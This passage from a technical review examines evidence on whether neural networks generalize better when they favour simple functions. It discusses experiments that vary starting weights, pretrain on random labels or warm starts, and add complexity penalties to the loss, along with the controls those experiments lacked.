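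Training gets easier in the chaotic regime, provided that the learning rate is small enough. Training is usually hard because a network learns some patterns in the labels much more slowly than others. The ratio between the fastest and slowest rates is the kernel's condition number, which approaches 1 in the chaotic regime as depth increases. In the ordered regime, where χ₁ is below 1, the ratio grows exponentially with depth. Very deep networks in the ordered regime are therefore nearly impossible to train, but they should generalize when training succeeds.

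Xiao and colleagues tested these predictions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image), using 400 combinations of weight spread and depth. Far into the chaotic regime, all the networks reached perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy was about 10 percent, which is chance for ten classes.

This rules out a poor fit to the training data as the cause. A badly chosen learning rate probably isn't the cause either, since Xiao and colleagues set the rate separately for each combination, at a tenth of the theoretical maximum.

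Large starting weights might also reduce feature learning, the change in a network's internal representation of its inputs during training, because steps of ordinary size change large weights proportionally less. But in the theory of Xiao and colleagues, the kernel stays fixed in every regime, so no network learns features, and the chaotic ones still generalize worse. Mingard and colleagues froze every layer except the last in networks 16,384 units wide, then trained that layer on the seven-bit task. The resulting functions were about as complex as those learned by fully trained networks. Reduced feature learning is therefore not needed to explain the basic effect, although it could add to the loss of accuracy on images.

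The theory applies less exactly to Mingard and colleagues' networks, which were only 40 or 200 units wide. In the image experiments, they used the same learning rate of 0.001 for every σ_w. They report that the results held when they changed the learning rate, batch size and width, which makes a learning-rate artefact less likely. When they switched to a squared-error loss on the seven-bit task, however, they had to use networks 128 units wide because those with 40 units did not converge.

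The chaotic regime is also an imperfect test of simplicity, because it can remove more than the bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues show that as width, depth and σ_w all go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin flips, so every function is equally likely. The network then has no bias towards simplicity, but it also has no way to infer the output for one input from the output for another. It therefore can't generalize to any target, simple or complex. An accuracy loss near this limit shows the effect of having no useful preference, which may differ from the effect of preferring complex functions.

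### A multiplier in place of larger weights

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a method meant to avoid the side effects of larger starting weights. The method leaves the weights unchanged and multiplies the input to each activation function by a constant, α, so a layer with weights W, offsets b and activation function φ computes φ(α(Wx + b)). With tanh, sine and bell-shaped activation functions, a larger α makes the functions that random networks compute more complex.

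Under plain gradient descent, the multiplier affects optimization, although Teney and colleagues state that it mimics a rescaling of the weights "with no optimization side effects". Let V = αW be the effective weights, η the learning rate, and G the gradient of the loss with respect to V.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is αG.
2. A training step therefore changes W to W − ηαG.
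3. Multiplying through by α, the step changes V to V − α²ηG.

The effective weights and the offsets move as if the learning rate were α² times as large, which is 64 times for an α of 8. The output layer has no activation function after it, so its learning rate stays the same and the balance between the layers changes.

The problem is smaller in Teney and colleagues' experiments because they trained with Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. This largely cancels the factor of α in the first step, so V moves at about α times the learning rate instead of α² times. Since V also starts out α times as large, each step changes it by about the same proportion as before. This is closer to what they say, but a given proportional change in the weights may still alter the function more when α is large. Teney and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed at 0.001 or 0.002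 within each set of experiments.

Under plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate of the layers with the multiplier by α² makes the effective weights move at the original rate. The network is then identical, step for step, to one that has no multiplier but starts with weights α times as large. This is equivalent to the method of Mingard and colleagues, so it shares the drawback that steps of ordinary size change large weights proportionally less.

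A better control is to train networks with each value of α at a range of learning rates, and compare those that reach the same training loss. For each large α, the comparison should include networks with α = 1 and a learning rate α² times as high. If these networks keep their accuracy while networks with a large α lose theirs at every workable learning rate, step size does not explain the loss of accuracy.

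Layer normalization, which rescales the signals within each layer to a standard size, could provide a control for the side effects of enlarging the weights. Teney and colleagues found that with layer normalization, the size of the weights no longer affects the complexity of random networks, whatever the activation function. Enlarging the starting weights of a normalized tanh network would therefore change how quickly the weights move relative to their size, without making the network's initial function more complex. Any resulting loss of accuracy would have to come from the side effects.

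One of Teney and colleagues' own results suggests that such side effects do occur. The size of the weights doesn't affect the complexity of random ReLU networks, but when the researchers trained ReLU networks to reproduce a photograph, the networks learned different functions depending on the size of their starting weights. The researchers take this as a sign that large starting weights make optimization harder.

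However, a well-chosen α improves accuracy on modular arithmetic and on digits shown with a misleading colour, so the multiplier does not simply damage networks.

### A network with no preferred frequency

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low or high frequencies. It has a single hidden layer of sine units, each with a fixed frequency. Training changes only the height and phase of each wave. With random weights, all frequencies contribute equally, so the function looks like white noise.

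In one experiment, a network with a weakened preference for simple functions was trained to predict a pixel's brightness from its position, using 40 percent of the pixels of a 64-by-64 photograph of a cameraman. The network reproduced the training pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked essentially random. ReLU networks trained on the same pixels filled the gaps with smooth areas, producing a recognizable picture that lacked some of the fine detail.

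The sine network fits its training data, so difficulty in optimizing it does not explain the result. But it differs from the ReLU networks in other ways, since it has only one hidden layer and can't adjust its frequencies.

The kernel suggests why it fails. Correcting the brightness of one pixel adds a little of every wave. These waves reinforce each other at that pixel, but if all frequencies count equally, they roughly cancel everywhere else, so the correction barely changes other pixels. Those outside the training set therefore stay close to their random starting values. Deep chaotic networks fail in the same way. A preference for low frequencies prevents this by linking each pixel to its neighbours. Any other uneven mixture of frequencies also links some pixels to others, but whether those links help depends on the picture.

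## Experiments that start training from a complex function

Researchers can start a ReLU network from a complex function by first training it to compute one, since larger starting weights do not make its initial function more complex. The researchers then train the network on the real task and compare it with a network of the same architecture that started from ordinary random weights.

### Random labels first, correct labels second

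Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, did this with standard image classifiers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Make several copies of each training image and blank out a random share of the pixels in every copy.
2. Give each copy a random label, so that two nearly identical pictures of a cat may carry the labels "ship" and "frog".
3. Train a network from random weights with plain SGD until it fits all of these labels.
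4. Starting from the resulting weights, train the network on the original images with their correct labels.

Only a very irregular function can fit the random labels. Liu and colleagues illustrated this with two well-separated clusters of 50 points in a plane. A network trained on the correct labels from random weights learned a clean boundary between the clusters, about as far from both as possible. Another network, trained first on random labels, learned a contorted boundary. After further training on the correct labels, it classified every point correctly, but its boundary was still contorted and ran close to some of the points.

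The most detailed results are for ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues compared plain SGD with every combination of three common additions: momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one; ℓ2 regularization, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights; and data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

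| Added to plain SGD in the final stage | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| ℓ2 regularization | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and ℓ2 | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| ℓ2 and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99 percent in every case. With plain SGD, the random-label start lowered test accuracy by almost 29 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it lowered test accuracy by as much as 40 points for some architectures. Networks with either start needed about the same number of passes through the data to fit the correct labels, so harder optimization does not explain the drop in test accuracy.

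Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, as the size of the change divided by the size of the final weights. Starting from random weights, plain SGD moved them by about 0.9 to fit either the random or the correct labels. Starting from weights that already fitted the random labels, it moved them by only about 0.2 to fit the correct ones. SGD seems to have changed the complex function just enough to correct its outputs on the training examples.

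The evidence that the final functions were more complex is indirect. With plain SGD, ResNet50 (a deeper version of the network) ended with larger weight norms after first being trained on random labels. Weight norms are a rough proxy for complexity. Tiny deliberate changes to the images also caused errors more easily, which suggests that the network's decision boundaries were closer to the data.

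Test accuracy under plain SGD fell further as the number of randomly labelled copies grew. This trend is consistent with complexity increasing error, but it doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because more copies also mean a longer first stage and more wrong answers to learn.

### Why momentum removes the damage

Liu and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias towards simple functions is too weak to move a network away from a complex start without regularization. Momentum does not fit this explanation well. It does not penalize complexity, yet momentum alone reduced the damage to 0.2 points, while ℓ2 regularization and data augmentation each left about 4 points. Liu and colleagues do not establish the exact mechanism.

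Momentum may work by making the steps larger. In the usual form, the optimizer keeps a running total v of past gradients and updates the weights w at each step:

v ← 0.9v + g, then w ← w − ηv,

where g is the current gradient and η the learning rate. If the gradient stays roughly constant, v approaches g × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10g. The weights then move as if the learning rate were ten times as high. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rates with and without momentum, so their momentum runs resemble plain SGD with a starting rate of 1 instead of 0.1. They acknowledge that an unusually large learning rate might free plain SGD from a bad start. A run at ten times the rate without momentum would test this explanation directly.

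ℓ2 regularization may work in a similar way. ResNet18 normally uses batch normalization, a relative of layer normalization, so halving a layer's weights leaves the function almost unchanged but doubles the gradient. The next step is twice as long while the weights are half as large, so it changes them four times as much in proportion.

The distances that Liu and colleagues report are consistent with the weights shrinking heavily. With all three additions, ResNet18's weights moved by 12.4 times their final size after the random-label start. By the triangle inequality, the starting weights must have been at least 11 times as large as the final ones. Much of the distance was therefore a change of scale, which is a poor measure of how far the function moved.

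Data augmentation probably works differently. Plain SGD nearly stops changing the weights once the network fits every training image, because the gradients become tiny. New random crops and flips keep producing errors, so the weights keep changing. They also train the network to give slightly altered pictures the same label, the opposite of what it learned from the randomly labelled copies.

On this account, the complex start does damage when training stops close to it, and anything that moves the weights far enough away removes that damage. Alternatively, larger steps may themselves favour simpler functions, in which case momentum would act as an indirect complexity penalty. Momentum also raised accuracy by more than 4 points from a random start, so its benefit is not limited to undoing the first stage.

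An experiment with the Adam optimizer gives the step-size explanation mixed support. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a small, noisy dataset before the full, clean one, and found that tuning Adam's momentum setting barely improved test accuracy. The explanation predicts this, because Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up, so more momentum doesn't lengthen its steps in the long run. However, raising another of Adam's settings, ε, recovered some accuracy even though it makes the steps smaller, so step size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

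### A damaged starting state

Learning random labels might also damage the network, regardless of the function it computes. The network could become harder to train, or some of its units could stop responding to inputs. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input contributes nothing and receives no gradient, so SGD may never reactivate it.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) found that training on random labels can help or harm later learning. They trained networks on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on 25,000 different images. Between the two stages, they rescaled the weights to their original size so that larger weights could not explain the results.

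The networks often learned the second set faster than networks that started from random weights. Maennel and colleagues traced the speedup to the early layers, whose weights had lined up with the main directions of variation in the images. In a small network, they reproduced nearly all the benefit by drawing new first-layer weights at random from a distribution with the same alignment.

With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the networks learned the second set of images more slowly. Many units in the later layers had specialized in the first set, and their activity dropped abruptly when training switched to the second, which reduced the networks' effective capacity. Widening the networks helped because enough units then stayed active.

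The inactive units explain the slower training but do not seem to explain the lower test accuracy. Maennel and colleagues mention that test accuracy on correctly labelled images was lower in both settings, including the one where training was faster and most units stayed active. They did not investigate why.

They also used momentum in every experiment and test accuracy still fell, so momentum does not always prevent the drop. Their experiments differ from the ResNet18 experiment of Liu and colleagues in the architecture, the second set of images and the rescaled weights, and any of these could explain the different result.

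Lee and colleagues tested the lost-trainability explanation more directly. They first trained networks on a tenth of the images, with half of their labels randomized, and then on the whole dataset with correct labels. They tried four methods meant to preserve trainability, including one that resets inactive units and one that changes the activation function so that a unit always passes on some signal. The figures below are test accuracies for two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes.

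| Start and method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 83.5% | 43.9% |
| Start from noisy subset | 70.4% | 11.5% |
| Same, with a trainability method | 67.8% to 70.5% | 11.8% to 12.7% |
| Same, with ℓ2 regularization | 73.5% | 22.1% |
| Same, with data augmentation | 84.0% | 22.7% |
| Same, after shrinking weights towards their initial values | 77.1% | 22.9% |
| Same, with shrinking, ℓ2 and augmentation | 91.0% | 37.6% |
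| Random start with augmentation | 92.4% | 46.3% |

The trainability methods recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. The networks from the noisy start had lost little trainability, since they still reached 99.8 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 97.2 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Lee and colleagues also found no consistent link between test accuracy and signs of damage such as large weights and inactive units.

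The momentum result of Liu and colleagues is further evidence against lasting damage. After learning random labels, a ResNet18 reached 56.0 percent accuracy with plain SGD and 89.0 percent with momentum, on the same images and labels. If training on random labels had permanently destroyed some of the network's capacity, changing the optimizer should not have restored almost all of the accuracy.

### Warm starts without wrong labels

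Lost trainability and inactive units are therefore poor explanations for most of the lost accuracy. But a network can also generalize badly after a first stage of training with only correct labels.

A warm start means beginning a new training run with the weights from an earlier one. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with Adam reached 74.4 percent accuracy on new images after a warm start and 78.0 percent when it started from random weights. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 35.0 and 41.4 percent. Warm starts did not lower training accuracy, but even a few passes through the first half of the data were enough to lower accuracy on new images.

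These losses are much smaller than the 29 points in the random-label experiment, but the first stage used only correct labels. It is also hard to see why fitting half of the correct labels should produce a more complex function than fitting all of them.

Lee and colleagues varied the size of the first-stage dataset and the quality of its labels separately, which allows a more direct comparison of the two effects. The second stage always used the full dataset with correct labels.

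| Data in the first stage | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All images, correct labels | 81% | 43% |
| All images, half the labels randomized | 75% | 30% |
| A tenth of the images, correct labels | 74% | 18% |
| A tenth of the images, half the labels randomized | 69% | 12% |

On CIFAR-10, training first on a small, clean dataset did about as much harm as training first on a large, noisy one, and on Tiny ImageNet it did considerably more. Yet memorizing the noise requires a far more complex function. Listing the 5,000 correct CIFAR-10 labels takes at most about 17,000 bits, while recording the noise takes about 120,000 bits when half of the 50,000 labels are randomized.

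If complexity at the start caused the damage, the large, noisy dataset should have done more harm than the small one. But the comparison has two weaknesses. The networks may not have memorized all of the noise in 100 passes through the large dataset. Lee and colleagues also kept the total number of training steps equal, so the networks saw each image in the small dataset 1,000 times.

Ash and Adams propose a remedy that provides a cleaner test, because it can change the weights without changing the function. Before the second stage, they multiply every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and add a little random noise. In a ReLU network without bias terms or batch normalization, the multiplication scales every layer's output but leaves the predicted class the same for every input. A ResNet with batch normalization also keeps its accuracy unless λ is extremely small.

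Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, adding 1,000 images at a time, and before each round they shrank its weights and added noise to them. Accuracy on test images tended to rise with the amount of shrinking, although the noise often helped too. Shrinking the weights leaves the network's decisions almost unchanged, so the function it starts each round with is about as complex as it would be without shrinking. The harm from starting with already trained weights must therefore depend on something else about them, such as how easily training can move them. Smaller weights change proportionally more at each step, as they do with ℓ2 regularization.

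The learning rate had a similar effect. Ash and Adams tried three learning rates and four batch sizes in each stage, and some of the warm-started networks matched those that started from random weights. But these networks took just as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they avoided the damage by losing what they had learned in the first stage.

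Research on plasticity, a trained network's ability to keep learning, also shows that trainability and generalization can change in opposite directions. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) studied dropout, which switches off random units during training. When they repeatedly reshuffled the labels of handwritten digits, networks with dropout lost trainability faster. But in a warm-start experiment on CIFAR-100, dropout raised test accuracy by 10.9 points after a warm start and by 10.1 points after a random one, so the gap between the two starts barely changed.

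Park and colleagues propose replacing ReLU with a unit that randomly passes on either only positive or only negative signals. They report that this preserves trainability and reduces the damage from a warm start. They also prove that the method pushes a two-layer network towards linear behaviour. The improvement could therefore come from a stronger preference for simple functions, better trainability, or both.

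### Starting from a high-frequency function

Some researchers have tried to set the complexity of the starting function more precisely. Ramasinghe, MacDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How You Start Matters for Generalization*, trained small ReLU networks to fit points spaced one unit apart on the wave sin(πx). From ordinary random weights, the network learned this wave, the slowest one that fits the points. When they first trained it to compute the much faster wave sin(10πx) and then trained it on the points, it learned the slow wave but kept the fast one added to it.

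They argue that high frequencies in the starting function cause poor generalization, because training mostly changes low frequencies and stops once these fit the data. They support this with a theorem that covers essentially all networks trained by gradient descent. It shows that the effect of training on a frequency approaches zero as the frequency goes to infinity. The theorem doesn't determine how quickly the effect shrinks, so it can't predict whether a particular wave will remain after training.

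The fast wave in this experiment was unusually likely to survive training because it completes exactly five cycles between neighbouring training points, and so has the same value at all of them. It therefore affects the training loss only as a constant would, and the network can easily cancel a constant. As with the wiggle in the toy case, the network can then fit the data without removing the wave. A fast wave with different values at the training points would raise the loss, and training would have to change it or compensate for it.

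Another experiment by Ramasinghe and colleagues suggests that the frequencies in the starting function do not fully determine what a network learns. They prepared two networks with bell-shaped activation functions so that both started with only low frequencies. They gave the first network small random weights and trained the second to output a constant. After training on the same points, the first network learned a smooth curve and the second an erratic one. Ramasinghe and colleagues attribute this to how quickly each network learned high frequencies relative to low ones. This relative speed depends on the weights and the architecture, and it can differ between two networks that compute nearly the same function.

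For images, Ramasinghe and colleagues could not use sine waves in the same way, because a product of sine waves over thousands of pixels is almost zero everywhere. Instead, they first trained the networks on shuffled labels, which is the same kind of intervention that Liu and colleagues used. They tested nine architectures on three datasets without data augmentation. Every network reached 100 percent training accuracy, but test accuracy fell in every case. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 fell from 82.4 to 69.0 percent. Among the other architectures, the smallest drop was from 86.7 to 80.9 percent and the largest from 86.7 to 49.3 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, ResNet-18 fell from 66.9 to 49.2 percent.

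To confirm that shuffled labels had raised the frequencies, they measured how strongly the output responded to small changes in the pixels. The response was stronger after training on shuffled labels. But multiplying a network's output by ten also makes the response ten times as strong, without adding high frequencies. Training that makes a network more confident can enlarge its outputs, so the measurement is only a rough check.

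After the second stage, a network may also still give some of the wrong answers it learned from random labels. To separate this effect from that of complexity, an experiment could first train a network on a simple but irrelevant rule, such as grouping photographs by overall brightness. If this reduced final accuracy as much as random labels do, complexity would not be needed to explain the drop. If it reduced accuracy much less when the weights moved equally far in the second stage, the case for complexity would be stronger.

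### Architecture as a common cause

Teney and colleagues reject the causal claim of Ramasinghe and colleagues. They argue that the architecture biases the network towards functions of a certain complexity, both at random initialization and after training. The complexities of the starting and final functions would then be correlated even if the starting function had no effect on the final one.

This explains the pattern among networks that start from random weights. Sine networks tend to begin and end training with high frequencies, while ReLU networks tend to begin and end with low ones. Teney and colleagues also took ReLU networks that had learned a detailed picture and shuffled the weights within each layer, after which the networks computed simple functions again. Complexity in a ReLU network therefore seems to depend on a precise arrangement of the weights, which a random draw will almost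 never produce.

But Liu and colleagues used the same architecture, images and correct labels for both groups and changed only the starting weights, so nothing the groups shared can explain the difference between them. The ReLU networks that started from weights trained on random labels ended close to those weights and generalized far worse under plain SGD. The starting weights therefore influenced the result in these experiments, whether or not the complexity of the starting function was the reason.

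In their own experiment, Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex solution in an architecture biased towards simplicity, and the network did not end at a complex solution. They conclude that this disproves the causal relation. The experiment shows that a complex start need not lead to a complex result, but one case can't rule out an effect under other conditions.

Step size could partly explain why the findings differ. The same random-label start was very harmful without momentum but almost harmless with it. In a related experiment on fitting pictures, Teney and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.02, 20 times the default. If they used a similar rate here, training may have moved the network away from its complex start.

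The difference could also come from the training data. When the training pixels are scattered at random over a picture, a leftover high-frequency pattern causes errors at many of them, which training has to correct. In the experiment by Ramasinghe and colleagues, the fast wave caused no error at the evenly spaced training points, so training had nothing to correct. Image classifiers may be closer to the second case, because 50,000 photographs leave a network's output unconstrained on most possible images. The network can fit every training example and still keep much of an old function elsewhere.

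Both sides can therefore be partly right. A ReLU architecture makes simple functions easy to reach, but this helps only if training moves the weights far enough. When a small correction is enough to fit the data, the network can keep much of the function it started with.

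## Experiments that add a reward or penalty for complexity to the training loss

The influence of a complex start can fade during training, whereas a complexity term in the training loss acts at every step:

total loss = data loss + λ × complexity.

The data loss measures how badly the network fits its training labels, and λ sets how much complexity counts. A positive λ penalizes complexity and pushes training towards simpler functions, while a negative λ rewards complexity and pushes training towards more complex ones.

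*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2021), *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2022) and *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* all use a positive λ, which penalizes complexity, so they test whether networks do better when they are simpler than usual. The direct test of whether complexity does harm would be a negative λ, which rewards complexity.

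### How the added term interferes with fitting

A model with a single weight w shows the problem. Let the data loss be (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1, and let the complexity be w²/2. Adding λ times the complexity to the data loss moves the minimum to w = 1/(1 + λ).

| λ | Final weight | Data loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −1 or below | grows without limit | grows without limit |

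The fit gets worse with either sign, and more so with the reward. If test accuracy fell, the worse fit could be the reason.

The term also changes which learning rates allow training to converge. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − η(1 + λ), where η is the learning rate. With η = 1.5 and no penalty, the factor is −0.5, so the distance halves at every step. Raising λ to 0.5 changes the factor to −1.25, so the distance grows by a quarter at every step and training diverges.

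Large networks have many weights that can change without affecting the fit. A penalty on complexity can therefore simplify the function while barely raising the data loss, but a reward may increase complexity without limit. For example, if the reward is for the average squared slope of the outputs, scaling up all the outputs increases it without changing any predicted class. If the network already classifies every training example correctly, this also lowers the usual classification loss, so training can keep enlarging the outputs. An experimenter could avoid this by using a measure that ignores the scale of the outputs, or by penalizing the squared distance from a target complexity above the level that ordinary training reaches.

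Several controls help to tell the effect of complexity from that of harder optimization:

- **Match the training loss as well as the training accuracy.** In a two-class task, a network that gives every correct label a probability of 51 percent is as accurate as one that gives it 99.9 percent. Their losses per example are 0.67 and 0.001.
- **Retune the learning rate for each λ.** Otherwise a rate that suits one value may be too large for another.
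- **Vary λ in small steps.** A sudden collapse in accuracy suggests unstable training.
- **Vary the timing.** If the term only gets in the way of fitting, the network should recover once the experimenter removes it.
- **Add an unrelated term with equally large gradients.** For example, an experimenter could compute the gradient of the complexity term and shuffle its entries within each layer, using the same shuffle throughout training. The disturbance would be as large but would no longer point towards simplicity or complexity.

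### The Fisher trace

Jastrzębski and colleagues penalize the trace of the Fisher information matrix:

Tr(F) = average of ‖∂ℓ(x, ŷ)/∂θ‖².

Here x is a training input, ŷ is a label drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities, ℓ is the loss and θ denotes the weights. The trace approximates sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves around the current weights, so it measures the function's complexity only indirectly.

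When the learning rate is too small, the trace rises sharply early in training, which the researchers call a catastrophic Fisher explosion. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-100, using a tenth of the best learning rate raised the trace's peak from 51 to 148 and lowered test accuracy from 45.9 to 36.9 percent, although the network still fitted almost every training image.

The researchers then kept the small learning rate and added the penalty. SimpleCNN in the table is a small convolutional network.

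| Network and dataset | Test accuracy, best rate | Test accuracy, small rate | Test accuracy, small rate with penalty | Training accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | 54.7% | 52.6% | 56.7% | 81.1% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 45.9% | 36.9% | 49.9% | 97.7% |
| SimpleCNN, CIFAR-10 | 76.9% | 71.3% | 79.7% | 93.8% |

The penalty more than made up for the test accuracy lost to the small learning rate. But it also lowered training accuracy, which was close to 100 percent without it, so these comparisons are not between interpolating solutions.

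This is clearer when some labels are wrong. When Jastrzębski and colleagues randomized a quarter of the CIFAR-100 labels, the penalty raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 41.7 to 60.2 percent, but it also cut the final training accuracy on correctly labelled images from 99.8 to 79.5 percent. The penalty slows learning most on the wrongly labelled images, because they produce larger gradients, but it also slows learning on the rest. Part of its benefit therefore comes from preventing the network from fully fitting the training data.

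A Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 gives cleaner evidence. The penalty raised its test accuracy to 57.1 percent, from 54.0 percent at the best learning rate without the penalty. Training accuracy with the penalty was 99.99 percent.

The researchers also penalized how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input pixels, which is closer to penalizing the function itself. This raised VGG-11's test accuracy from 36.9 to 45.3 percent while training accuracy stayed above 99.8 percent. Evidently, a smoother function can help without fitting the training data noticeably worse. But this penalty helped less than the Fisher trace penalty in four of the five settings, so smoothness may not account for all of the trace penalty's benefit.

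The penalty's effect depended heavily on when it began. Jastrzębski and colleagues switched it on after 1 to 128 passes through the data. A short delay sometimes helped, but late starts gave clearly worse test accuracy and did not make up for the small learning rate. In another experiment, they trained one network with strong regularization and one with weak regularization for 20 passes, then continued training from each network eight times with weak regularization. The runs with a low early trace tended to end in flatter regions of the loss. Early regularization can thus have lasting effects, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the complexity of the final function.

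### Geometric complexity

Dherin and colleagues use a measure that applies to the function directly. Geometric complexity is the average squared slope of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, taken before the outputs become probabilities:

GC = average over training inputs x of ‖∇ₓf(x)‖².

They added this term to the loss for a fully connected network on MNIST, with five strengths and five random starts for each. As the strength increased, geometric complexity fell and test accuracy rose. They saw the same trend for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, but with only one run per strength. They stopped those runs before test accuracy had peaked because the computation was so slow, so the penalty may only have made the network improve sooner.

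The toy case from the theory section averaged the squared slope over all inputs, but geometric complexity averages it only over the training inputs, which can be misleading. If the training inputs are the whole numbers and the target is y = x, the straight line has a geometric complexity of 1. The curve x − sin(2πx)/(2π) passes through every training point too, but it is flat at each of them, like a staircase with rounded steps. Its geometric complexity is 0, although its mean squared slope over all inputs is 1.5 and its mean squared test error is about 0.013. A strong enough penalty would favour this curve over the straight line, which is the correct answer. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a function can score low and still be rough where there are no training data.

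Their best-matched comparison varies the learning rate instead of adding an explicit penalty. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at five rates from 0.005 to 0.2. Every network reached a training loss of about zero, and the higher rates gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Dherin, Munn and Barrett had already found in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) that higher rates lowered the slope in the same kind of network.

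One theoretical explanation is that gradient descent with learning rate h approximately follows a smooth path down a slightly different loss, L + (h/4)‖∇L‖², where L is the original loss. The added term penalizes steep gradients with respect to the weights, and the penalty grows with the learning rate. Dherin and colleagues prove an inequality by which, under certain conditions, this penalty also limits how steeply the network's output changes with its inputs.

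Changing the learning rate therefore also changes complexity. An experimenter who lowers it to keep training stable while rewarding complexity also weakens the built-in penalty on complexity, so a fair comparison would include a network trained at the same low rate without the reward.

### Effective degree

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* describes a penalty based on how a network's predictions change between training examples. The method blends two training images in varying proportions and fits a polynomial to the network's predictions on the blends. The polynomial's effective degree is Σ k|c_k|, where c_k is the coefficient of the term of degree k. For example, coefficients of 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0.1 for degrees zero to three give 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.7. The effective degree is low when predictions change in a straight line and high when they swing back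 and forth.

Early in training, the classification loss pushes predictions away from a constant, while the penalty pulls them towards one. On CIFAR-10, the researchers therefore raised λ gradually from zero over the first 100 of 300 passes through the data. They also replaced the predictions at the two ends of each path with the correct labels, so that the penalty would not oppose correct answers there.

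Several networks in the table are transformers, which can use information from every part of the input when processing any other part. CLIP was first trained to match pictures with captions, and BERT is a language model.

| Network and task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| Larger vision transformer, ImageNet | 71.4% | 72.8% |
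| Same, with a better training recipe | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Same, average of five out-of-distribution test sets | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| BERT, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 70.3% | 71.1% |

The BERT gain is smaller than the spread between runs, which was almost 2 points, but the image results are more consistent.

Some of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from the correct labels at the ends of the paths. Without them, the penalized network reached 90.0 percent, still 2.2 points above the ordinary one. Mixup, which trains the network on blended images with blended labels, reached 88.8 percent, so exposure to blended images probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

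In another check, the researchers computed the penalty on paths between images of random pixels. Accuracy was 87.3 percent, slightly below that of the ordinary network. Using random pixels comes close to adding an unrelated term, so the result shows that an extra term of this form doesn't help by itself. But the gradients may have been much smaller on random pixels, where a network can easily give nearly constant predictions.

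The same experiments included Jacobian regularization, which is essentially the penalty on geometric complexity. The best of five strengths gave 87.8 percent, no better than the ordinary network. The other complexity penalty had added 3 points on the same architecture and images. The two penalties may simplify different aspects of the function, as in the cholesterol example, or Jacobian regularization may have simplified it less. Measuring both networks with both complexity scores would help to tell which explanation is right.

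### Which controls the experiments used

| Control | Fisher trace | Geometric complexity | Effective degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal training loss | No, and training accuracy often fell | Only when varying the learning rate | Not reported |
| Learning rate retuned with the penalty | No | No | No |
| Several values of λ | Yes, mostly reporting the best | Yes | Yes, mostly reporting the best |
| Different timing | Yes | No | No, though λ often rose gradually |
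| Unrelated term with equal gradients | No, only related penalties | No | Partly, with random pixels |

The missing controls matter less when accuracy rises than they would if it fell. If researchers choose the learning rate without the penalty and then add the penalty, a poorly matched learning rate can only hide some of the benefit. Jastrzębski and colleagues chose the learning rate this way in a second set of experiments, which used data augmentation, and the penalty still helped in four of five settings. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised test accuracy from 54.7 to 60.0 percent. In an experiment that rewards complexity, a poorly matched learning rate would lower accuracy, and the drop would look like harm from complexity.

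### Why a useful penalty does not imply a harmful reward

If accuracy varies smoothly with λ, a very small reward should have the opposite effect to a very small penalty. But these studies mostly report the best result from several sizeable penalties, which is weak evidence about the effect of a reward of the same size.

A reward for complexity also does not necessarily have the opposite effect on error from a penalty. In the toy case, the wiggle in x + 0.2·sin(πx) already has the lowest possible frequency, so a penalty on the mean squared slope can only reduce the wiggle's height, which lowers the error. A reward can raise the frequency instead, which leaves the error unchanged.

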